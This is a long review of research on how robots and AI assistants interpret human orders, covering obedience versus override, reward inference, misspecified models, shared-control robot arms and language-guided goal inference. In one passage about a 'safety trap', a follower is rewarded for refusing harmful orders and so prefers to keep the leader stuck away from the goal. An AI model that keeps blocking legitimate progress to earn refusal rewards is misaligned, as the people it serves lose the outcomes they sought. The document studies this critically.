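Guide dogs are a real example of assistants that can refuse orders. If a handler who can't see an approaching car tells the dog to cross the road, a trained dog will stay where it is. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models this situation as a game between a leader, who gives orders, and a follower, who obeys or disobeys. Neither player makes noisy-rational errors.

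The leader can tell which actions reach the goal immediately, but can't distinguish harmful actions from other actions that don't reach it. The follower can distinguish all three kinds. When the follower disobeys, nothing changes and the leader gives another order. The leader gets 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for being harmed. The follower gets 1 for refusing a harmful order and −1 for refusing a harmless one. In a single round, it does best by refusing harmful orders and obeying all others.

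A follower that only needs to recognize harm doesn't have to infer the leader's reward function or estimate β, so it avoids many of the problems with the noisy-rational model. However, it won't correct a mistaken order that is harmless, such as an order to take a slow road.

Over several rounds, the pair can enter what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, a set of situations from which the leader can't reach the goal and in which every harmless action leads to another one in the set. The follower can keep the leader safe there forever. The payoffs even give the follower a reason to prefer the trap, since it earns 1 each time it refuses a harmful order.

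Hornig and Mirsky argue that optimal play still reaches the goal whenever a safe path exists, because the leader can keep ordering actions that lead towards the goal and the follower loses 1 each time it refuses. But this requires the leader to know which harmless actions lead there. A leader who doesn't may order a turn that leads into a trap, and a follower that refuses only immediately harmful orders will obey.

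*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) suggests that an assistant should also work out the plan behind an order. In one example, a handler asks a guide robot to take a turn that is safe but leads to a crossing they can't safely use. A robot that recognizes the plan can propose another route before they reach the crossing. This could keep the pair out of many dangerous situations, but the robot would again have to infer what the person wants, which it doesn't have to do in the simpler game.

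### Is noise a poor theory of human error?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that noisy rationality leaves out the systematic ways people depart from the best choice. People react to how a question is framed, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and misjudge very high and very low probabilities. Many everyday problems are also too complex to solve exactly, so people rely on rules of thumb.

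Adding a list of known biases to the model only partly solves the problem, since the list may be incomplete. The robot could instead learn the biases from behavior, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that a preference for simple explanations can't rule out absurd ones, such as that a person who always orders A really wants B and reliably chooses the opposite of what they want.

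Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose using resource rationality to narrow the possibilities. On this view, many apparent mistakes come from using limited time and mental effort sensibly. For example, people may act out of habit because planning every decision would take too long. A robot could therefore expect mistakes that save effort, and give more weight to decisions that people thought about longer.

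Limited effort explains the short-sighted passenger better than noise does, because ignoring the end of a trip saves effort. This explanation partly overlaps with the noisy-rational model, which Ortega and Braun also derived from limited effort. The proposal to trust longer deliberation needs caution, because in experiments by Enke and colleagues, people who spent longer on a problem did barely better than others with the same incentives.

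Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also raise the deeper objection that people act for reasons, such as wanting to be honest or helpful, and often construct their preferences from those reasons when they have to choose. A reward function ranks the options but leaves out the reasons for the ranking, so it may be a poor guide to what the person would want in a new situation. Orders raise the same difficulty. A person could say "Drive slowly" because a child is asleep or because the road is icy, and a robot that doesn't know the reason can't tell whether the order still applies when the child wakes up.

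Defenders of the simple model can reply that it is practical. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that it is useful, and researchers have extended it to many kinds of feedback, including language. Laidlaw and Dragan point out that it can make accurate predictions in new environments without much human data, as long as people act close to optimally, whereas models trained by imitation usually need many examples from the environment where they will be used. Ghosal and colleagues' results also show that a fitted β can be useful even if the person's errors aren't random.

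The reply is strongest for short, familiar tasks in which the person can see what each action will do. It is much weaker when an action's bad effects come later or the robot has information that the person lacks, because the same mistake can then recur in every order. With a lower β, the robot learns more slowly from such orders but can still learn the wrong thing.

A robot can sometimes find the cause by telling the person what they may have overlooked. If the passenger hears that the bridge is closed and changes the order, missing information was probably the problem. If they repeat the order, the car has better evidence that they want to go there. Mentioning the traffic jam could help the short-sighted passenger in the same way, though errors persisted in Enke and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that some biases would remain even after a reminder.

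## Preferences and options missing from the robot's model

Suppose a car can take its passenger through a tunnel or over a hill. The tunnel saves 4 minutes and carries 1 unit less risk, so it scores 6 higher under the cautious passenger's weights of 1 and −2. But this passenger is afraid of tunnels, which lowers the tunnel's value to them by 8 and makes the hill road better by 2. With β = 1, they order the hill road 88% of the time.

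The car has no feature for tunnels. Under its model, a passenger with β = 1 would order the hill road about once in 400 trips, and only by mistake. If the car knows the two weights and fits β to ten orders, nine of them for the hill road, the best fit is β = 0. The car then treats the passenger's choices as random, so it keeps driving through the tunnel and also ignores what they say about speed. The passenger loses 2 on each trip through the tunnel, but would lose only 0.24 on average if the car obeyed every order.

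Orders that fit the model badly can therefore mean two things. The person may be unreliable, which is a reason to override them, or the model may be incomplete, which is a reason to obey. A fitted β can't distinguish the two, because it measures only how well the orders match rewards that the robot can represent. (A lasting bias can produce the same poor fit.)

### Too few features and too many

Milli and colleagues simulated this problem with the same ten-action setup. The person's reward depended on ten features, but the maximum-likelihood robot modeled either fewer features or extra ones that had no effect on the reward.

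Robots with missing features obeyed less than they would have with the right model, and robots with irrelevant features obeyed more. Missing features could make the autonomy advantage negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a blindly obedient robot. With irrelevant features, the advantage was still positive and approached the maximum.

The difference arises partly because a robot that acts on an estimate of θ takes only actions that some set of weights would make best. If its model includes only one feature, just two of the ten actions qualify, the one with the most of that feature and the one with the least. With two features, about 5.5 of the ten qualify on average in this setup. With nine or more, all ten do. Each missing feature can therefore mean that the robot will never carry out some sensible orders.

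Extra features, by contrast, can make the robot more likely to obey mistaken orders. If the car also tracks how many red houses stand along each route, it can interpret a mistaken order as a sign that the person likes red houses, and obey. As the car receives more orders, the weight it estimates for red houses shrinks towards zero.

Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few. The extra features protect the robot's obedience, but they make any remaining gaps in its model harder to find. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) points out that a robot with a richer model is more likely to find some explanation for what a person did, even if it is the wrong one. The robot then needs much more human input before it becomes clear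 that no single explanation fits everything.

### Checking the first ten orders

Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect missing features:

1. The robot obeys the first ten orders, whatever they are.
2. For each of these orders, it computes the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ from that order alone.
3. It checks whether the ordered action is the best one under that estimate, and calculates the share of the ten orders that pass.
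4. If the share is clearly below one, the robot keeps obeying from then on. Otherwise, it switches to acting on an estimate from all the orders.

By Theorem 4, an order fails this test only if no weights could justify it. Milli and colleagues call such an order dominated. (They write that the share should be near one if "undominated" orders are rare, but the argument works only if dominated ones are rare.) In their simulation, a robot with all ten features would never see a dominated order, but if it had only one feature, each order would pass only a little more than 20% of the time, so the robot would almost certainly notice the problem within ten orders.

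With missing features, the robot that used this test earned a higher advantage than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot. With no missing features, the two did equally well after the first ten rounds. The initial obedience doesn't reduce the robot's advantage in the long run, since Milli and colleagues show that a robot can mix in any amount of blind obedience and still reach the maximum advantage, as long as the amount fades to zero. They don't know of a similarly simple test for the posterior-mean robot, which isn't guaranteed to obey first orders.

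The test misses many gaps. A robot whose model includes nine of the ten features always passes, because for each of the ten actions, some weights on those nine features can justify it. The test also never fails when there are only two options and their features differ. If the tunnel car can use any weights, it can explain the choice of the hill road as a taste for risk. It then passes the test and may take needless risks on trips with no tunnel. Checking each order separately also misses contradictions between the explanations for different orders.

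False alarms are also possible. Suppose only one feature matters and the robot knows it, but the person orders at random. Eight out of ten orders will fail the test, and the robot will keep obeying random orders. To set the threshold well, a designer needs to know how many dominated orders the person would give by mistake, which depends on β. Carey adds that the test can't be trusted if the robot's model is broken.

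### Handing back control

When β is low for every known goal, the shared-control system of Zurek and colleagues treats the poor fit as a sign that its model is incomplete and leaves the person in full control.

Zurek and colleagues show why the probability of the most likely goal can't be used for this. They simulated a person steering perfectly towards a goal that was missing from the robot's model. Neither of the two goals in the model fitted the path well, but one fitted less badly. Because the probabilities of the goals in the model have to add up to 1, the robot soon gave that one a probability close to 1. A rule based on this probability would have taken all control away from the person, whereas the estimates of β stayed low enough to leave the person in control. A robot that interprets orders has the same weakness, since its posterior shows which reward function fits the orders best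 but not whether any fits them well.

Eleven people then tried the system on a simulated arm, which they steered with a keyboard. Zurek and colleagues compared it with no help and with an older method that helped more as the arm got closer to the predicted goal. When the robot's model included the goal, the new system reduced key presses and error compared with no help, and did about as well as the older method.

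The other two tasks, reaching a new goal and pouring from a cup, were unknown to the robot. The older method pulled the arm towards the wrong goal. With the new system, people needed significantly fewer key presses and made smaller errors than with the older method. They did about as well as with no help, which is the expected result when a system leaves control to the person. After five demonstrations of each new task, the robot could assist with both. Its help reduced people's effort on both tasks and made the pouring motion more efficient.

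Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that their system can mistake an unsteady hand for an unknown goal, but they didn't test how often this happens. Most of their participants had technical backgrounds, all were between 20 and 30, and none had to control a real robot arm with a joystick.

### Obeying without learning

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues instead use low apparent rationality to limit how much the robot learns from a correction. In their experiments, a person pushes a robot arm to correct its path as it carries a cup. The robot estimates β from how efficiently the push changes the features in its model. A push straight down efficiently brings the cup closer to the table, but a mostly sideways push that happens to lower the cup gets a low β, so the robot barely changes its weights.

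Twelve people compared this method with one that used a fixed β. When they corrected something for which the robot had no feature, such as the angle of the cup, estimating β significantly reduced the harm from learning the wrong thing. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did about equally well. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same idea and scales each update in proportion to the estimated β.

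Bobu and colleagues suggest that an assistive robot could dismiss a correction it can't explain and carry on with its task, while a robot working jointly with a person could stop and ask. Dismissing an order would mean overriding it, which seems to conflict with handing back control. The robot could instead carry out the order without learning from it, since those are separate decisions. The tunnel car, for example, could take the hill road and leave its estimate of the passenger's taste for risk unchanged. That would serve the passenger on this trip without causing worse decisions on later ones.

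A low β is still an uncertain sign of a missing feature, because β can also be low when the model is complete. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm while keeping the cup away from a laptop, a feature the robot knew. The most likely β was about 100 for one good demonstration but about 1 for all 12 together, because two of them came too close to the laptop. β can also be high when an important feature is missing. In another test, people kept the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature. Some of their paths also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that they cared about the laptop.

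### Asking about a particular feature

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, replace the single coefficient with one for each feature:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ(path)).

Here βᵢ measures how consistently the person attends to feature i. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the probability, so demonstrations can't show whether a person who ignores a feature doesn't care about it or didn't attend to it.

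Their robot looks for relevant features whose values vary widely between demonstrations, since people keep the features they attend to fairly constant. It then asks for new demonstrations, saying, for example, that it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop. When it learns from these, it gives a high β to the feature it asked about and a low β to the others.

Twelve people taught a real robot arm to carry a mug. Naming the uncertain feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalized scale. Asking for demonstrations without guidance made the reward worse by 0.018, and showing people the robot's current behavior first made it worse by 0.016. Most of the gain came from knowing which β to raise. Without that weighting, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017.

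Merker and colleagues told participants in advance that all four features mattered, so nobody in the study was indifferent to any of them. The method also requires a list of candidate features. A car using it could ask about risk, but it could ask about tunnels only if someone had put them on the list.

### Duplicate options

The robot's choice set can be wrong even if its features are right. If a passenger is indifferent between a coast road and a motorway, the noisy-rational formula gives each a probability of 1/2. If the map lists the motorway twice, under two names, the formula gives each of the three entries 1/3, so the predicted chance of an order for the coast road falls to 1/3.

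Duplicates also affect what the robot learns. Suppose one road is better by 1, the car gives the coast road a 20% chance of being the better one, and β = 1. The passenger orders the coast road:

| Times the map lists the motorway | Chance that an indifferent passenger orders the coast road | Probability that the coast road is better, after the order | Car's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 40% | override |
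| 2 | 33% | 48% | override |
| 3 | 25% | 52% | obey |

The car treats the order as stronger evidence because the passenger seems to have rejected more alternatives. An order for the motorway would become weaker evidence in the same way.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for this by dividing each option's weight by its total similarity to all the options, including itself:

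P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a) / Σ s(a, b).

The similarity s(a, b) is highest when two options have identical features and falls as their features move apart. If the two motorway entries are identical and the coast road is completely different, the method halves the weight of each motorway entry, so the probabilities become 1/2 for the coast road and 1/4 for each motorway entry. The method also handles near-duplicates, which matter for robot movements because any path has countless slight variations. The designer must decide how close two options must be to count as similar, or estimate this from how the options are spread out.

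To test the model on people, Bobu and colleagues showed online participants a grid with an obstacle and asked them to choose a path around it. With one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. A second group saw two more good paths on the right, and 41% of them went left. The noisy-rational model predicted 23%, and the similarity model predicted 47.5%. Only 37 people were in the second group, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 25% to 57%, a range that narrowly excludes the noisy-rational prediction.

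The similarity model isn't always better for learning. In simulations, each model inferred rewards more accurately from people who behaved as it assumed. With a real arm, the similarity model gave more consistent results from one demonstration when the robot compared it with a small sample of possible paths, but less consistent results from 12 demonstrations combined. The similarity model also depends on the features the robot uses to describe its options. If the tunnel and the hill road took equally long and were equally risky, the car would treat them as duplicates, even if the difference between them mattered to the passenger.

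Language models that learn from people's comparisons between answers have a similar problem. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives the example of a person choosing between the messages "dog" and "cat". Adding "feline" shouldn't make them less likely to choose "dog", but the usual model predicts that it will. According to *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), adding near-copies of an answer can change the rewards that the standard method learns. Those rewards depend on how often an answer beats the others on average, so copying a weak rival raises an answer's reward. The paper proves that giving less weight to similar answers fixes this. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls resistance to near-copies a natural first benchmark for reward learning.

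### Options the person never considered

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack with more peanuts on the shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

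Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grid worlds, where a person demonstrated a path to a goal across squares containing lava. They ran 24 trials for each type of error and measured how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's true choice set:

| Could the person choose the best option? | Robot's assumed choice set | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
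| yes | too small | 0.04 |
| yes | too large | −0.04 |
| yes | includes some wrong options and omits some real ones | −0.001 |
| no | too large | 0.23 |
| no | includes some wrong options and omits some real ones | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero for every type, so most errors didn't change the robot's behavior. The high average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, including one of 24.7. These can happen when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's assumed set. For example, suppose a person knows only two bad paths and picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot assumes they could have taken several shorter paths with less lava, and its set omits the worse path they rejected, it infers that they wanted a long path through lava.

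Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a large choice set, which is more likely to include something worse than what the person chose. Avoiding disasters is a good reason to do this, but the small gain in the second row is weak support. That row exactly mirrors the first because swapping the robot's assumed set with the person's actual set turns one type of error into the other. They also suggest that a robot should fall back on a safe policy if the person chooses something outside the set it assumed, because that set must then be wrong.

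The most common mistake in modeling orders may be to assume that the person knows everything the robot can do. Cundy and Filan note that people tend to choose among methods they already use. Someone crossing a city may consider walking or taking a taxi but never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, so if they take a taxi, a robot shouldn't infer that they like sitting in taxis. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) similarly notes that people who specify a reward for a robot rely on their beliefs about its capabilities, which can be very wrong.

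Suppose a household robot can sweep or vacuum, but its owner knows only about sweeping. Sweeping is worth 2 to them and doing nothing is worth 0. Vacuuming is worth 4 to people who don't mind noise and 0 to people who hate it. The robot gives its owner an 80% chance of not minding noise and assumes β = 1. The owner orders it to sweep:

| Options the robot assumes the owner considered | Probability that the owner doesn't mind noise, after the order | Robot's action |
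| --- | --- | --- |
| sweep, nothing (correct) | 80% | vacuum (override) |
| sweep, vacuum, nothing | 37% | sweep (obey) |
| sweep, three near-identical vacuum settings, nothing | 21% | sweep (obey) |

A robot that assumes too large a choice set obeys, but for the wrong reason. After three orders to sweep, the robot in the second row estimates only a 1% chance that its owner doesn't mind noise. It will therefore avoid noise in other tasks and have no reason to suggest the vacuum cleaner. Correcting for duplicates raises the 21% only to 37%, not to the correct 80%, because the robot still assumes that its owner rejected the vacuum cleaner.

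It can be just as bad for the robot to assume wrongly that its owner doesn't know about the vacuum cleaner. If the owner does know about it and hates the noise, the robot will vacuum however often they tell it to sweep. Being uncertain about what the owner knows doesn't solve the problem. If the robot starts with even odds that its owner knows about the vacuum cleaner, its belief that they don't mind noise stays at about 70% after one, two or three orders to sweep, so it vacuums each time.

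More orders of the same kind won't help this robot, but it can tell its owner that it can also vacuum. If the owner still orders it to sweep, the robot knows they have considered both options. The probability that the owner doesn't mind noise then falls from 80% to 37%, and the robot sweeps.

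## Commands given by hand controls and in natural language

The command "sweep" specifies exactly one action, but many commands are less exact. A push on a joystick moves a robot arm a few centimetres but doesn't indicate which object the person wants to pick up. "Get the red key" is ambiguous if there are three red keys.

To learn from such commands, a robot needs a model with two parts. The first gives the probability that a person with a certain goal intends a certain plan, which the noisy-rational formula can supply. The second gives the probability that a person with that plan produces this particular command:

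P(command | goal) = Σ P(command | plan) × P(plan | goal),

where the sum runs over the possible plans. In the earlier examples, each order matched exactly one action, so the second part was unnecessary. Joystick commands don't strictly need it either, because each push is itself a small action. Sentences do.

### A push on the joystick as a noisy step

Steering a robot arm by hand is slow, partly because a joystick usually controls fewer directions of movement than the arm has. In assistive teleoperation, also called shared autonomy, the robot guesses where the person is trying to move the arm and helps them move it there.

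Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, treat each push as a noisy step towards one of several known goals. They use Ziebart and colleagues' model, in which the probability of a push falls exponentially with its cost, including the cost of the path that remains. (Jain and Argall's fitted coefficient belongs to a simpler model of the same kind, which scores only the direction of the push.)

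Suppose a cup stands ahead of the arm to the left and a bottle ahead to the right. For someone who wants the cup, a step left is worth 1, a step forward 0.8 and a step right 0. For someone who wants the bottle, the values of left and right switch. With β = 1, each push to the left multiplies the odds for the cup by e, so the robot's belief in the cup rises from 50% to 73% after one push and 88% after two. A push forward is equally likely for both goals, so it leaves the belief unchanged.

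The robot must not count its own movements as evidence of the person's goal. Suppose it assigns an 88% probability to the cup being the goal. If it moves left by itself and treats that step as the person's, the probability rises to 95%, and after another such step to 98%, although the person has done nothing. Javdani and colleagues avoid this feedback by updating the probability only on what the person does with the controls.

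### Blending and hindsight

Once the robot has a guess, it can combine its own movement with the person's. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, describe many earlier systems with one formula:

robot's movement = (1 − α) × person's input + α × robot's own plan.

At α = 0 the robot obeys every push, and at α = 1 it ignores them all. At values in between, it partly overrides the person at every moment, which a robot choosing between two separate actions can't do. But if the person steers left around a glass and the robot plans to go right, averaging the two commands equally sends the robot straight toward the glass.

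Most systems raise α as the robot becomes more confident about the goal. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* recommends this, and the shared-control system in the previous section used an estimate of β to do it. With this approach, the robot gives little help while it is unsure of the goal, even if some movement would be useful whatever the person wants.

Javdani and colleagues' robot instead averages over all the goals. For each movement, it computes the expected cost

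Σ P(goal) × cost of the movement if that is the goal,

and chooses the movement with the lowest total. This is the same idea as the posterior-mean robot. The calculation pretends that the robot will learn the true goal right after its next step, which is why they call the method hindsight optimization. The pretence makes the problem much easier to solve, but it also means that the robot never sees any value in a question or in a movement meant to reveal the goal. Javdani and colleagues think this suits joysticks, since the person keeps supplying information anyway.

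In the cup and bottle example, the robot starts by moving forward, which is worth 0.8 for either goal. After one push to the left, the probability that the person wants the cup is 73%, so a step left has an expected value of 0.73 and the robot still goes forward. It turns left only after a second push. Because the robot can move against the person's input in this way, Javdani and colleagues add a penalty for departing from that input. With a penalty of 0.1 in this example, the robot would follow the first push.

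### Faster help that people like less

Dragan and Srinivasa tested how much help people want. Eight students steered a robot towards the farther of two objects by moving their own arms. In a timid mode, the robot's share of control rose with its confidence but never reached 100%. In an aggressive mode, it took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. Half of the tasks were hard, and in half the robot initially headed for the wrong object.

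On hard tasks where the robot was right, every participant was faster with aggressive help and preferred it. When the robot was wrong, they were faster with timid help and clearly preferred it. On easy tasks where the robot was right, opinions split, and some people chose the timid mode because they felt more in control, even though it was slightly slower.

Overall, the aggressive mode took 19.4 seconds longer, compared with an average task time of about 28 seconds. That average depends heavily on how often the robot guesses wrong, which the experimenters set at half the time. People also said that after seeing the robot make a mistake, they stopped trusting the aggressive mode and couldn't tell from its motion whether it was right. In a longer paper, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) conclude that the amount of help should depend on the robot's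 confidence in itself, its confidence in the user, and the particular user.

Javdani and colleagues compared their method with a version of this blending. Ten people, all with experience in robotics, used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup with each system. They were significantly faster with hindsight optimization (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021). Yet they tended to prefer blending, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimization). This preference wasn't statistically significant, but it was the opposite of what Javdani and colleagues had predicted.

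Participants knew that the new method was faster, but one of them still disliked "feeling it has a mind of it's own". Those who preferred the new method had often changed how they steered, letting the robot do most of the work and correcting it only when necessary, while those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the robot's simple distance-based cost function didn't match how these people wanted to reach the object. If so, part of the dissatisfaction came from an incomplete reward function, not from a general dislike of help.

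In a later experiment, reported in Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, 24 people steered an arm towards a single object whose position the robot knew, so the robot could not guess the wrong goal. As α rose from 0 to 1, paths became shorter, but people agreed less with statements about feeling in control of the arm. Path length and sense of control had a correlation of 0.52, but α affected both, so this doesn't show that longer paths make people feel more in control. In some trials with a lot of help, the path was nearly direct and people still rated their sense of control above neutral.

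Collier and colleagues then gave people a dial to set α themselves. The average setting was close to 0.5 in about 54% of 192 trials and 0 in 5%. It was close to 1, or nearly full automation, in only 20%, even though that gave the shortest paths. The dial started each trial at 0.5, which may have drawn people towards the middle. They could adjust it before or during a trial, but in two-thirds of trials they didn't change it once the trial had begun.

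Most participants were under 30, and Collier and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to people with disabilities. They cite an earlier three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries, who put in less effort with a fully automatic arm but were on average more satisfied with a manual one.

People's sense of control also seems to depend on who set the robot up. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), participants rated robots for household tasks and felt largely in control of an autonomous robot if they had programmed it. For risky tasks, such as making a snack for a child with allergies, they had a significantly stronger preference for robots that prioritized their control.

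Some people dislike losing control, and a designer can represent this by giving control a value of its own. In the two-action example with a 20% prior on A and β = 1, overriding an order for A has an expected gain of about 0.19. If the person loses more than that from being overridden, the robot should obey, even though the order is probably a mistake by its estimate. Milli and colleagues' model leaves out this loss, so their autonomy advantage overstates the benefit of an override for such people.

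Newer systems often blend without guessing a goal. *SAPS* (2026) combines a person's steering with movements from a pretrained model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. *BlenDAgger* (2026) blends in a person's corrections while a robot practises a task, then trains the robot on the blended movement. Neither method uses a list of possible goals, so neither can fail because the person's goal is missing from it. But with α = 0.5, a robot trained with BlenDAgger carries out and learns from only half of each correction.

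### From a goal to a sentence

A person who gives an order in words has to turn the intended action into a sentence, a step the joystick doesn't have. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) models this step separately, using a method called *cooperative language-guided inverse plan search*, or CLIPS. The researchers tested it mainly in a grid world called Doors, Keys & Gems, in which a person wants one of four gems. Locked doors block the way, each door needs a key of its own color, and an assistant can fetch keys or open doors.

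The model explains a sentence in four stages:

1. The person has a goal, such as the red gem. The assistant starts by considering every goal equally likely.
2. The person makes a joint plan, covering both their own actions and the assistant's. Each pair of actions has a probability proportional to exp(−β × expected cost of reaching the goal). The assistant doesn't know β, so it starts with a prior over β and averages over the possible values.
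3. If the person decides to speak, they look some steps ahead in the plan, pick out the important actions, such as handing over a key, and choose a few of these at random. This selection is the command.
4. A language model gives the probability of each sentence that could express the command. Its prompt contains a few examples, such as a formal command to hand over a blue key paired with "Hand me the blue key."

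The assistant then uses Bayes' rule to infer the person's goal and plan from the sentence. For each goal and plan, it adds up the probabilities of all the commands that could have led to the sentence. It also uses the person's movements, since someone who walks towards a blue key probably has a plan that needs it. Like Javdani and colleagues' robot, it then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost.

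CLIPS also must not count its own behavior as evidence of the person's goal. If the assistant has stood still so far and treats this as part of the person's plan, it will conclude that the person wants a gem they can reach without help.

The second stage differs from Milli and colleagues' model, in which the person chooses one robot action, because here the person expects to do part of the work. "I'm getting the blue key, can you open the green door?" makes sense as a description of a joint plan, but its first half isn't an order.

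### An ambiguous sentence is not an irrational order

Suppose there are two red keys, and the robot has watched the person walk towards a door that the farther one probably opens, so it gives the nearer key a 20% chance of being the right one. The right key is worth 1 more than the wrong one, and β = 2. The person says, "Can you get the red key?"

A robot without a model of wording has to turn this sentence into one action before it can apply the noisy-rational formula. If it always assumes the nearer red key, it treats the sentence as an order for that key, raises that key's probability to 65% and fetches it. A robot that models the wording finds that the sentence fits both keys equally well, so it leaves the nearer key's probability at 20% and fetches the farther key.

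Clearer sentences fall in between. The table shows how the result depends on how often the person would use a sentence for each key:

| Used when the person means the nearer key | Used when they mean the farther key | Probability that the nearer key is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of the time | 50% of the time | 20% |
| 80% of the time | 20% of the time | 40% |
| 50% of the time | never | 65% |

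The robot would also get the 40% in the second row from a perfectly clear order if β were 1. So an unclear sentence from a reliable person can have the same effect on the robot's belief as a clear sentence from a less reliable person. But the robot should ask "Which key?" in the first case and "Are you sure?" in the second.

Confusing the two also distorts what the robot learns about the person. Suppose a person always intends the right key, but the robot picks the wrong red key in four cases out of ten. If the robot later learns which key was right and attributes every error to the person, it will estimate β at 0.41. The robot in the two-action example starts to obey only at 1.39, so with this estimate it would override even clear orders.

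### What the tests of CLIPS found

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and their coauthors wrote 30 problems for the grid world and 25 for VirtualHome, a simulated household with 6 to 12 possible tasks. In one household problem, the person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to work out that it needs three of each.

The table compares CLIPS with versions of the same method that used only the sentence or only the person's actions, and with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images:

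| Method | Probability on the true goal, grid world | Same, VirtualHome | Length of the resulting plan in the grid world, relative to CLIPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Language only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.68 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | not tested | not tested |

No method could reach 1, because some problems don't contain enough information to tell the goals apart. An assistant that interpreted each sentence literally took about 1.5 times as many steps as CLIPS.

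The researchers also showed 100 people 15 of the grid-world problems each. Participants marked the gems they thought the person in the problem might want and chose how the assistant should help. Based on their answers, the average probability of the true goal was 0.67. CLIPS's results correlated closely with the average human ratings, at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for ways of helping.

In one problem, the person asked for a single red key, but two locked red doors stood between them and the red gem. CLIPS was able to fetch two keys because it models a command as a partial summary of a plan, so leaving out the second key is normal. In another problem, the person asked the assistant to unlock a red door when there were two. CLIPS opened the one that led to both the blue gem and the green gem, so it didn't have to know which gem the person wanted.

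These results are good evidence that context helps a robot interpret incomplete sentences, but they are much weaker evidence about overriding mistakes, because the paper's examples involve ambiguous, partial and shared instructions rather than people asking for the wrong thing. The researchers also wrote the instructions themselves and used a simulated person to measure how long the plans took.

### Successors with larger language models

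GPT-4V scored hardly better than a random guess among four gems, but that result is now mainly of historical interest. The need to list possible goals is a more lasting difficulty. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) describes hand-written goals as a limitation of earlier Bayesian methods because they make open-ended instructions hard to handle. It counts CLIPS among the newer methods that address this by using a language model. When tested, though, CLIPS still checked every goal on a fixed list, which becomes impractical when the list is very long.

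Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, dropped the explicit probabilities and prompted language models to work out what the person wanted. They tested the models on 20 scenarios with grids from the CLIPS problems. Eight instructions were clear, six left something out and six had several possible meanings. When prompted with general instructions and two worked problems, GPT-4o identified the person's intention in 50% of scenarios and DeepSeek-R1 in 60%. With seven examples of step-by-step reasoning, the models reached 85% and 80% respectively. The 52 human participants averaged 80%.

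The comparison slightly favors the models, because the people had seen only the shorter set of instructions. With 20 scenarios, the gap between 80% and 85% is also only one answer. Still, a prompt can apparently do much of what CLIPS does with an explicit model, at least in this small world. But the designer loses the separate β. If a prompted model departs from an instruction, the designer can't tell from its structure whether it treated the sentence as unclear or the person as wrong.

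Other work keeps the probabilities but uses a language model to propose the goals. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that helps someone cook after hearing a vague wish such as "I want something sweet and healthy." The robot updates a list of possible dishes as the person picks up ingredients, and asks a question when its uncertainty exceeds a penalty for interrupting. This penalty is high just after a question and then falls.

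Across 967 simulated meals, the robot made 4.9 unnecessary moves per meal without questions and 3.1 with questions and a larger language model. A method that inferred goals from dialogue alone made 13.4. The robot asked an average of about two questions per meal. It decides whether to ask based only on how uncertain it is, so it would be no more likely to ask about a dangerous allergen than about the color of the sauce. The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds, and the tests with real people consisted of three trials.

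### Reliable about some words but not others

Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested whether language models learn how far they can rely on context to fill in what a particular speaker leaves out. A speaker tells the model to stack colored blocks and sometimes omits the color or the number. The natural assumption is that the new stack should match the last one. This is always right for one speaker but right in only 4 of 12 such cases for the other, although the second speaker's complete instructions are always reliable.

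No single β describes the second speaker, because a low value would make the robot give too little weight to their clear instructions and a high value would make it rely too much on its own guesses about the unclear ones.

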